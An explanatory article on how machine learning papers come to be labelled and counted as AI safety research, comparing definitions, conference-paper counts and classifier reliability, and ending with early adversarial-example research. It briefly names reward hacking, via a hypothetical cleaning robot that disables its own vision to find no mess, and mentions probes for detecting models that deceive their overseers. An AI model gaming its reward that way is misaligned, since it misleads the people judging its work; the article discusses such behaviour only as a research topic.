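# How AI safety results are credited and labelled in machine learning research

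## What it means to record a result as AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through faulty design, loss of human control or deliberate misuse. Most of its technical side is machine learning. Safety researchers train and test models, and submit their papers to the same conferences as people who work on speech recognition or protein folding. Many of their results are also useful outside safety, so someone has to decide whether a given paper is recorded as safety research. Authors decide when they write the abstract, conference organizers when they sort submissions, and other researchers when they count the field's output years later. They often disagree, and no official register settles the matter. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks AI publications, had to write its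 own definition of AI safety research because it found no authoritative one, and no single safety category in the leading research repositories.

### One paper, several labels

An invented paper shows how little the content of a study settles. Suppose some researchers take an open language model, a program that learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. They feed it several thousand short statements, half of them true ("Lima is the capital of Peru") and half false. For each statement they copy out the activations, the numbers that pass through one middle layer of the network as it processes the text. Then they fit a probe, a small classifier whose only input is those numbers. In its simplest form the probe is a logistic regression:

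$P(\text{false}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and fitting means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate false statements from true ones. The language model's own weights don't change. The researchers then test the probe on topics that were not in its training data, and it classifies most of the statements correctly.

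Real papers come close to this. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that distinguished true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71 to 83 per cent. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the training examples come in pairs that differ only in the user's message, with the same answer from the model.

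The researchers could file their paper under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. They would then write about how the network represents truth, as *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) does, and reviewers would ask whether altering the activations along the direction $w$ changes the model's behaviour. They could also file it under language processing, as a study of how language models encode facts. Or they could present the probe as a reliability tool that warns when a chatbot is making things up. The honesty survey also covers that use, including probes that predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning from one attempt to the next. Or they could call the probe a lie detector for AI systems that might mislead the people overseeing them. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025)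 opens with this concern about AI deception.

Some of these framings differ technically, because a false statement need not be a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets only "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them false, so it has to define belief. One of its sufficient conditions for belief is that the model predicts a training corpus well and could not have done so without absorbing the fact. The safety label fits a probe that passes this kind of test better than one that sorts true from false sentences about capital cities. But the two probes use much the same apparatus, and a reader may not be able to tell from the abstract which one the researchers built.

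### Four grounds for the safety label

People who call the probe paper safety research may be judging by its authors' motive, its subject, how others use the result, or the community or funder behind it. These criteria often all lead to the same label, and disputes arise over papers where they lead to different ones.

Motive is the one ground for labelling a paper as safety research that its authors control. Silva and Oduro (2026) made it a formal criterion in *Whose Safety?*, a study of 69,290 conference papers. A language model first sorted each paper by its main focus. A second pass then scored how central the safety or ethics concern was, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the primary goal, and papers that scored 1 were dropped. This "motivation gate" cut the number of candidate safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. It was also the least certain label in the study. When another model repeated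 the work, the two agreed on the gate for 85 per cent of papers, but their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's κ) was only 0.46, compared with 0.89 for the earlier decision to keep or drop a paper. Part of that gap is a statistical artefact, since κ falls when most papers get the same score, and a measure less sensitive to this gives 0.79. Still, motive is hard to judge from an abstract, and authors can easily add a sentence that changes the score. A sentence about deceptive AI would raise the probe paper's score even though the experiment would be the same.

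Classifying papers by subject avoids guessing at what researchers wanted, but it leaves room to argue over the rules for which subjects count as safety. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety when it gives general insight into how models represent or reason, even on toy models, and classify explanations meant for affected people as ethics. Under that rule, the probe paper qualifies as safety whatever its motivation, though it may then fail the motivation test.

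How a result is used arguably matters most for safety itself, but it is the hardest basis for labelling the result because the use comes last. A company might build the probe into a monitor for deceptive agents five years after its inventors published it as linguistics, and another might use the same weights to improve a search product. The paper's record might not show either use.

A paper's acknowledgements can show its funding and its ties to the AI safety community. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examines why a model's outputs disagree with its internal representations of truthfulness. Much of its reference list is language-processing research, but its funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) began as a project in the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a training programme for people who want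 to work on AI safety. Someone who classifies papers by these ties would count both as AI safety research, but would miss an identical experiment by a professor with no such ties, and might count anything a safety-minded foundation paid for.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Evaluations and robustness research raise the same problem as interpretability. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can exploit a software flaw or how often it flatters users. Nearly every machine learning paper tests a model somehow, so a safety evaluation differs from other tests only in what it measures and why. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change, for example when a speech recogniser is used in a noisy room. Adversarial robustness is the special case where someone has designed the input to make the model fail.

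Whether such work counts depends heavily on the definition. The narrow definition of AI safety covers research on misalignment (a system pursuing goals its designers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable AI systems. Silva and Oduro chose it because, they argued, it governs which risks trigger action in the companies' own safety frameworks. They put robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models in a separate class, which amounts to reliability research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which classes 8.3 per cent of papers accepted at two leading conferences in 2026 as safety research, draws a similar line and calls the boundary inherently fuzzy. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses an even narrower definition, confining the field to long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning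 systems with the full range of human abilities.

The broad definition adds robustness, uncertainty, verification and explanation for any machine learning system. ETO's version covers all research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Its topics include adversarial inputs, explainability, undesired bias and the testing of deployed systems. It excludes general work on accuracy or efficiency, and most work on privacy. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) went further and counted AI ethics and AI policy as branches of safety, alongside the technical branch.

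Under ETO's rules, the probe paper would probably count as safety research because it concerns explainability, though ETO treats papers as less likely to qualify if their main selling point is a higher benchmark score. Under the narrow definition, the lie-detector version would count as safety research and the chatbot-warning version as reliability research. Both definitions are defensible, since the broad one follows the ordinary engineering sense of "safe" and the narrow one follows the particular dangers that led people to found a separate field. Figures for the amount of safety research are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

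### The agendas of 2016 and 2021

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that a superintelligent machine would destroy humanity. Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned such worries into a technical programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. They thought one could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it led to needless speculation. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper as an attempt to ground safety concerns in real machine learning research.

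The agenda has five problems, which its authors illustrated with an office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for an environment free of messes, it disables its own vision so that it finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people can't check every item.
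- Safe exploration: while experimenting with ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that worked in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

From the start, much of what the safety label covered was work that other machine learning researchers were already doing under other names. Amodei and colleagues pointed to a large existing literature on robustness and safe exploration. They listed transparency, which they described as understanding what complicated systems are doing, only as a related problem, alongside fairness, privacy and attacks on machine learning systems. In 2016 the probe paper would therefore have been related to the safety agenda but not part of it.

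The same probe experiment, unchanged, would have counted as safety research under an agenda published five years later. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the earlier agenda, defined the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. It set out four problems: robustness, which means withstanding hazards, including adversaries; monitoring, which means identifying hazards; alignment, which means building models that pursue hard-to-specify human values; and systemic safety, which means using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. Under monitoring, it called for models that assert only what they believe, so that a human monitor gets an accurate picture, and for tools to inspect models for hidden functions. *The Ethics of Advanced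 AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the later agenda is wider in scope.

This widening also brought in popular topics. Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem for how neglected it was, and gave adversarial robustness the lowest mark, which was for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. The scope has grown further since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers risk assessment, building reliable systems and control after deployment. It now also makes society's resilience to AI failures a separate main area, with topics as far from model training as screening DNA orders.

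ETO's rules ordinarily exclude research agendas, so a count that followed them would tend to leave out both documents that did much to define the field.

### How machine learning records and credits its results

Most machine learning papers first appear as preprints, manuscripts that researchers post on an open server, usually arXiv, before or without peer review. The posting date supports a claim to have reported a result first. Researchers choose a subject category when they post, and safety texts appear in several. In Silva and Oduro's reference list, the 2021 agenda is under machine learning, the first Singapore Consensus under artificial intelligence, and the *International AI Safety Report* under computers and society. Some influential papers remain preprints. Google's research site lists the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues as a preprint, so a count of only the conference papers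 there would miss it.

Researchers gain professional standing mainly through the main track, the principal peer-reviewed programme of a conference. The main tracks of the best-known conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions. Acceptance shows employers and funders that reviewers found the work sound and new. Accepted papers also carry subject labels. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, lists every paper accepted at ICML in 2026 with exactly one primary area, out of 84 in use, and up to 25 keywords. The probe paper could have "interpretability", "truthfulness" and "safety" among its keywords, but a count by primary area would place it in only one field.

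Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference that take early work, review it more lightly and bring less prestige. ICLR's 2026 list includes two workshops on AI agents, one with hallucinations and reliability in its title and the other with safety and security. The probe paper could plausibly go to either. Counts of safety research often leave out less formal work. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, and Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which lack peer review and can duplicate a later conference paper. But Juric and colleagues observed in 2020 that considerable interesting safety work appears only as preprints or on blogs, which is why Arb Research includes blog posts in its catalogue of the field.

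By convention, a paper's first author did most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Footnotes can adjust this credit. The 2016 agenda has a footnote marking Amodei and Olah as equal contributors, so Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as "Amodei and Olah et al.", while *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* names only Amodei. Author order can also affect institutional credit. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* treats a company as the main organisation behind a paper only if the company's authors lead it.

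Papers also receive credit later, when other researchers cite them. Citations show that a paper got attention, but they are a noisy sign of how readers received it, which is one reason Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead. Citation counts also don't show whether the citing work is safety research, so a citation from a team building a deception monitor counts the same as one from a team tuning a search engine.

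### Two ways to get the label wrong

A safety result can go uncounted because it appears on a blog that no index covers, because its authors use another field's vocabulary, or because the work succeeded. *A genealogy of AI safety* argues that research directions rarely die and more often get absorbed. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs and is now standard practice. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for something similar across the whole field. They wrote that nobody asks for "safe bridges", only for bridges, because people take the safety for granted. If machine learning reached that point, the safety label would fade and the number of papers counted as safety research would decline.

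The opposite error is to count ordinary progress as safety. A better language model makes fewer factual mistakes, and its developer can report the drop as a safety gain even though all it did was train a better model. At the extreme, this becomes safetywashing, which means presenting improvements in general capabilities as progress in safety. Silva and Oduro kept reliability in its own class partly to guard against this.

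A rule that reduces undercounting tends to increase overcounting, and vice versa. ETO deliberately chose a broad definition, which includes papers that a narrower reader would call plain engineering. Silva and Oduro's gate excludes such papers, and probably some real safety work too. Undercounting deprives researchers of recognition and can lead a funder to pay for something that already exists, while overcounting makes the field look healthier than it is. Both errors can occur in robustness, interpretability, benchmarks and RLHF, and each case has to be tested for both because a critic who looks for only one will usually find it.

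## Counting safety papers at machine learning conferences

Published estimates of the share of machine learning research that is about safety range from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent, partly because they use different denominators. ETO looked for safety articles among everything written in English about AI, roughly a tenth of which concerns medicine. The AI Safety Research Tracker, the dataset behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Silva and Oduro added a fourth general conference (AAAI), three on language processing and three on ethics. Roytburg and Miller searched a similar group of conferences for both safety and ethics papers, to find out how often researchers in the two fields write together.

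| Count | Where it looked | Definition | Method | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles of all kinds, 2018–2023 | Broad | Classifier trained on staff labels and simple rules | About 45,000 (2%) |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | 55,794 accepted papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Narrow | Language model | 2,328 (4.2%) |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 main-track papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow | Language model, two passes | 2,182 (3.1%) |
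| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Broad | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 (2.8%), plus 609 mixed with ethics |

### How each group counted

The ETO figure comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*. A year earlier, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, also about 2 per cent of AI research. The number of safety articles in a six-year window therefore rose by half between the two releases, but safety's share hardly changed because the rest of AI research grew too.

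ETO's newest data cover 2019 to 2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new total for safety, but the country tables allow an estimate. The Almanac's AI safety page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. China's 6,772 articles, at 12 per cent, imply nearly the same number. The same calculation for AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share would now be near 3 per cent. Part of that rise may come from changes to the data. The American share of safety articles fell from 30 to 21 per cent between the last two releases, although their windows share five of their six years, and new research alone could hardly cause such a drop. Between those releases, ETO improved its records of where authors work and expanded its classification of research fields.

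To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which check for particular words, used the rules to label a larger training set, and fitted a logistic regression to that set. ETO's *Documentation* reports that in a test on articles labelled by staff, 73.1 per cent of those the model marked as safety were safety articles (its precision), and the model found 79.8 per cent of the safety articles (its recall).

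Precision is probably lower in the full corpus than in ETO's labelled articles, because ETO gathered many of these for looking related to safety. Only two or three in a hundred AI articles are related to safety, so even a small error rate matters. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of 1.8 million other articles would add 18,000 false safety articles, about a third of the estimated total. Some of ETO's rules also used the year of publication as a clue, so a little of the measured growth (312 per cent from 2018 to 2023) may come from the method.

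The Tracker used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort every accepted paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities. The model classed 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety (0.3 per cent). The share was only 1.5 per cent in 2023, then rose to 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 of 11,979 papers). The 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

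Silva and Oduro found almost the same curve. Their safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), with a similar jump from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Over the same six years, 1,320 of the Tracker's 41,114 papers are safety papers, or 3.2 per cent, against Silva and Oduro's 3.1. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because two counts with the same definition and closely related models ought to agree. Both studies used DeepSeek models, the names of their four classes nearly match, and all 17 of the Tracker's safety subtopics reappear among Silva and Oduro's 19.

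Roytburg and Miller worked differently. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each paper's main topic really was AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442. To tell safety from ethics in their analysis, they went back to the keywords and gave each paper a score:

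$\text{score} = \dfrac{\text{safety keywords matched}}{\text{safety keywords matched} + \text{ethics keywords matched}}$

A paper that matches two safety keywords and no ethics keywords scores 1 and counts as "pure safety". One that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed.

By this method, 2.8 per cent of the papers were pure safety, or 3.4 per cent including the mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller's broad definition gave about the same share as Silva and Oduro's narrow one, mainly because the two studies mostly counted different papers. Another reason is that Roytburg and Miller lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, and safety's share was high that year.

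### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro tested this directly by looking up Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own data. Of the 5,446 that came from conferences in their corpus, they could match 4,317 by title, venue and year. The table shows how their classifier had classified those papers. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, so the sum of a row may differ from its total by one or two.

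| Category in Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 514 (27.3%) | 583 (31.0%) | 604 (32.1%) | 181 (9.6%) |
| Explainability | 344 | 66 (19.2%) | 153 (44.5%) | 62 (18.0%) | 63 (18.3%) |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 98 (4.7%) | 94 (4.5%) | 201 (9.6%) | 1,696 (81.1%) |

Four out of five ethics papers kept the same label in both studies, but only 514 of the 1,882 safety papers did. The other 1,368 went to three other classes, for different reasons.

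The 583 reliability papers are the easiest to explain. Roytburg and Miller told Gemini that safety means making advanced AI systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", and their keywords include "out-of-distribution" and "formal verification". This follows the 2021 agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which robustness is a safety problem for any kind of model. Silva and Oduro's rules depend on the kind of model, so a paper on fooling an image classifier is reliability research, while a paper on fooling a language model or an agent is safety research. Roytburg and Miller would probably count a study of how well a road-sign classifier estimates its own uncertainty in fog as safety, since a car that misreads a sign can kill someone. Silva and Oduro would not, because nobody expects a road-sign classifier to escape human control.

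The largest group is the 604 papers that Silva and Oduro's classifier placed in general machine learning, the class for work with no safety, ethics or reliability focus. They explain that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward. Sometimes it has to learn from a fixed log of past decisions, which has no evidence about actions that nobody took. The program tends to overrate some of these actions, and does badly when it tries them. A conservative algorithm corrects for this by lowering the estimated value of any action that is rare in the log. An abstract about such an algorithm would naturally mention "distributional shift", which is on Roytburg and Miller's keyword list. It might also call the resulting behaviour safe, even if the researchers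 only wanted a higher score on a simulated walking robot.

It is debatable whether that paper is safety research. Distributional shift was one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda, and ETO's definition explicitly includes it. Safety researchers also seem likely to want a program that avoids actions it has no data on. But avoiding bad guesses is part of making any learning algorithm work, and if that counts as safety research, almost any work on learning algorithms might too. Gemini was instructed to look past keywords to a paper's core focus, so it presumably labelled many of these abstracts based on more than a shared word. Silva and Oduro don't break the 604 papers down by topic. Some may be safety work that their classifier missed, and others may only share the vocabulary, but the proportions are unknown.

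The 181 papers moved to ethics mostly because of scope rules. Silva and Oduro count work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of frontier-model safety, for example by testing a model's guardrails. They also count methods for training on private data as ethics, but attacks that extract private data from a language model as safety. The example of a safety paper that Roytburg and Miller gave Gemini was a new method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content. If the harmful content is a racial stereotype, the paper could easily count as ethics under Silva and Oduro's rules.

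Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition can add the reliability class to the safety class. Together, the two classes recover only 1,097 of the 1,882 papers (58 per cent), so the broad definition, as Roytburg and Miller applied it, is wider than the narrow definition plus reliability.

Even 514 may be too high, because the comparison used the classes from Silva and Oduro's first pass, which deliberately kept doubtful papers. Only 68.8 per cent of the safety papers later got through the motivation gate. At that rate, about 354 of the 514 would remain, or 19 per cent of the 1,882. The true number is probably higher than 354, since papers classed as safety in both studies are likely the clearer cases.

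The table also leaves out many papers that Silva and Oduro count as safety. Its safety column adds up to about 680 papers, while their first pass found 3,172. Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, which might account for about 700 of the missing 2,500, and some titles failed to match. Most of the rest presumably either matched no keyword or were rejected by Gemini. Roytburg and Miller's printed keyword list includes "jailbreaking" and "human feedback" but not unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, which Silva and Oduro count as safety.

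Agreement also varied with the conference. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Silva and Oduro's classifier placed 96.6 per cent of the matched papers in either ethics or safety. At NeurIPS it did so for only 37.3 per cent. The conference name therefore gives an outside reader a strong hint about a FAccT paper's label but no hint about a NeurIPS paper's.

### How far to trust the labels

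Careless classification could also produce a mismatch this large. All four methods relied on short descriptions of a paper, in most cases just its title and abstract. Silva and Oduro's model read at most 2,000 characters and had to choose a single class. It would have put the invented probe paper under safety or reliability depending on how its abstract was framed. A paper that serves both purposes can't appear in both classes, so every count of this kind measures the main emphasis of abstracts.

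Silva and Oduro checked their labels by giving the same prompts to a model from another developer, Gemma 4 26B A4B. On the choice among four classes, DeepSeek and Gemma agreed for 95 per cent of papers. That figure flatters them somewhat, because most papers at these conferences are plainly ordinary machine learning, and two models that knew nothing beyond this would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

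$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own usual rate for each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the four classes, κ was 0.85, which counts as almost perfect agreement on the usual scale.

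The motivation gate in the second pass fared much worse, with 85 per cent agreement but a κ of only 0.46. DeepSeek passed 77 per cent of the papers it saw. Suppose that Gemma had passed 77 per cent too. By luck alone, they would both pass a paper 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3 per cent of the time, and both reject it 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3 per cent of the time. That makes $p_e$ = 0.646, and

$\kappa = \dfrac{0.85 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.58$

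This is already far below 85 per cent, though still above the published 0.46. For κ to fall to 0.46, $p_e$ has to be about 0.72, which happens if Gemma passed around 91 per cent of papers. Out of every 100 papers, the models would both pass about 76 and both reject about 9. In nearly all of the remaining 15, Gemma would have passed a paper that DeepSeek rejected. The same rates also give about 0.79 for Gwet's AC1, the alternative measure, which matches the models' score, so the reconstruction is probably close.

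The low κ is therefore only partly a statistical artefact. The models also differ in strictness, so a study that relied on Gemma would have reported more safety and ethics papers from the same conferences. In Silva and Oduro's study, one author read the 34 papers in the sample on which the models disagreed, and sided with the stricter DeepSeek on 29 of them. The same author found DeepSeek too lenient in the first pass. Of 30 disagreements about whether to keep a paper, DeepSeek was wrong in 18, each time because it had kept a paper that the author would have dropped. Both checks used the definitions in the prompts and covered only disagreements, so neither could find papers that both models got wrong.

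Roytburg and Miller report an even better result for their own filter, a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators. But they also report that the annotators agreed on 111 of 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be raw agreement, not corrected for chance. About half of the papers that reached the filter passed it, so the annotators would agree about half the time by chance, and kappa would be nearer 0.85, which is still good. The score applies only to papers that had already matched a keyword, so it does not account for safety papers that the keywords missed.

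Roytburg and Miller's test of the keywords is less reassuring. The safety keywords matched 91 per cent of a sample of known safety papers, but that sample came from the same surveys as the keywords. The keywords also matched 41 per cent of a sample of unrelated papers, so they added the language model. The combined filter seems to have worked unevenly across conferences. Gemini kept 602 of the 613 ICLR papers that had matched a keyword (98 per cent), but only 1,038 of 1,970 from NeurIPS (53 per cent). The two conferences publish much the same kind of work, and it is unclear why the rates differ so much.

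People don't necessarily label papers better than models do. When researchers outside ETO relabelled 256 articles using the same written definition, they agreed with ETO on only 75 per cent. The Tracker publishes the model's reasoning for each paper so that readers can check and dispute individual labels. Its creators also considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes contradicted each other.

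These tests suggest that most of the disagreement in the cross-check comes from definitions and search methods. About 5 per cent of all papers changed class when Silva and Oduro kept the prompt and changed the model. When they compared their labels with those of a team that had used another definition and a keyword search, 73 per cent of the safety papers were classed differently. The two percentages have different bases, and the 5 per cent includes many easy cases, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it.

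### What the counted papers are about

The Tracker and Silva and Oduro also sorted their safety papers by subtopic.

| Subtopic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
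| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All others | 116 (5.0%) | 192 (8.8%) |

Alignment training means training a model to behave as people intend, and red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. Control research is the study of how to limit the damage from a model that may be working against its operators.

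Even within the safety class, the boundary between red-teaming and adversarial robustness is fluid. Silva and Oduro found more than three times as many papers on red-teaming as on adversarial robustness, while the Tracker found slightly more on adversarial robustness. Together, the two subtopics make up 25.1 per cent of the Tracker's papers and 25.2 per cent of Silva and Oduro's. The two studies evidently counted about the same share of research on attacks and defences, but divided it differently between the subtopics. They also differ on which subtopic had more papers in 2020, when each study found only a few dozen safety papers.

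Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 per cent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. All three have uses beyond the dangers in the narrow definition. A company may train a model on people's preferences because customers like the result, and a linguist may study a network's internals out of curiosity about grammar. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk are the topics hardest to mistake for ordinary machine learning, and together they make up only 28 papers (1.3 per cent) in Silva and Oduro's count and 101 (4.3 per cent) in the Tracker's. So even under a narrow definition, someone could reasonably assign most of the conference papers that the classifiers counted as safety to another field.

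The topics of safety papers have changed quickly. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted for 2020, 56 per cent were about understanding models and 18 per cent were about the theory of rational agents, though these were only 19 and 6 papers. By 2025 the share about the theory of rational agents had fallen to 0.6 per cent, and about 60 per cent of a much larger total were about attacking language models, testing them or constraining what they do.

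### Evidence on safety work recorded as ordinary machine learning

Some safety researchers suspect that the wider field adopts their results without labelling them as safety, and the cross-check partly supports this suspicion. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety, 1,187 (63 per cent) fall under reliability or general machine learning in the other study. Under the broad definition, then, a narrow count leaves out most safety work.

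Someone who accepts the narrow definition can read the same 1,187 papers as evidence that Roytburg and Miller overcounted. The table can't show which reading is right, because neither set of labels is a standard for judging the other. A better test would be to have several people, including some with no stake in the safety field, read in full a random sample of the 604 general machine learning papers. The narrow count would be missing safety work if most of the sampled papers addressed a hazard, while the broad count would be inflated if most only mentioned distributional shift while trying to improve a benchmark score.

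The counts are also only indirect evidence about credit. The suspicion is about what authors write, which subject area a conference assigns and how later researchers describe a result. All four counts record how a classifier categorized a text afterwards. A paper may list "AI safety" among its keywords and still be counted as general machine learning, or be counted as safety when its authors never thought of it that way.

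The growth figures also depend on how papers are classified. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 580 in 2024, a 17-fold increase. Over the same years, the yearly total of safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's data rose from 510 to 1,871, less than fourfold. Ethics grew more slowly than safety, which explains some of the difference. Another part may come from the rule that an attack on a language model is safety research and an attack on an image classifier is reliability research. When researchers who study attacks moved from image classifiers to language models, their papers moved into the safety class, which would have raised the count even if they had published no more than before. Silva and Oduro plan to release labels for both classes, so anyone could then combine the yearly safety and reliability counts and see how much of the growth remains. Changes in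 wording would be harder to correct for. If more authors now mention misuse or deception in their abstracts because reviewers and funders care about them, a classifier that reads abstracts will label more papers as safety research.

The Tracker also misses work outside the main conferences, so it advises treating its figures as a measure of how safety is entering wider AI research, not as a census of the safety field. This gap may be one reason why control research is nearly absent from its results. ETO's corpus does include preprints, but its broad definition of safety makes it a poor guide to how much narrow safety work the conferences miss.

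Citations are the one measure of credit in ETO's data. ETO reports that its safety articles from 2018 to 2023 were cited 28 times each on average, compared with 16 times for AI articles in general. Safety research, broadly defined, therefore gets more attention on average than AI research in general. But the broad definition includes popular subjects such as adversarial inputs and explainability, and a few famous papers can raise an average.

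## Adversarial robustness, from image classifiers to language models

Papers on attacks and defences make up about a quarter of the safety papers in both narrow counts, but the topic existed for years before many people called it safety. It began with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier choose the wrong category, and they presented this as a puzzle about learning.

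### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$

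Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so they approximated it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, a leading classifier of the time labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

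Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to some handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero. The adversarial examples also transferred between networks. The team split 60,000 digits in half and trained separate networks on the two halves. Images altered to fool one network, with the changes somewhat enlarged, fooled a network trained on the other half 43 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size.

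Szegedy and colleagues described these failures as "blind spots" and asked how a network could do well on new images yet fail on near copies of them. They saw adversarial examples as a way to improve training and didn't discuss security. A small network trained partly on them made errors on fewer than 1.2 per cent of test digits, compared with about 1.3 per cent for a standard method of preventing overfitting.

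A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. If every input can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst change moves each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then shifts by

$\epsilon \, m \, n$

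where $n$ is now the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per input, the shift is 10.5, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Random changes mostly cancel out, which is why noise is so much weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness.

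They too presented better accuracy as the practical benefit. Training on adversarial examples lowered one network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and a larger version averaged 0.78 per cent. The same kind of training cut the error on adversarial digits far more, from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but the abstract ends with the improvement on ordinary digits. Judged by their authors' stated motives, both papers would count as mainstream machine learning.

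### Competing claims to the topic

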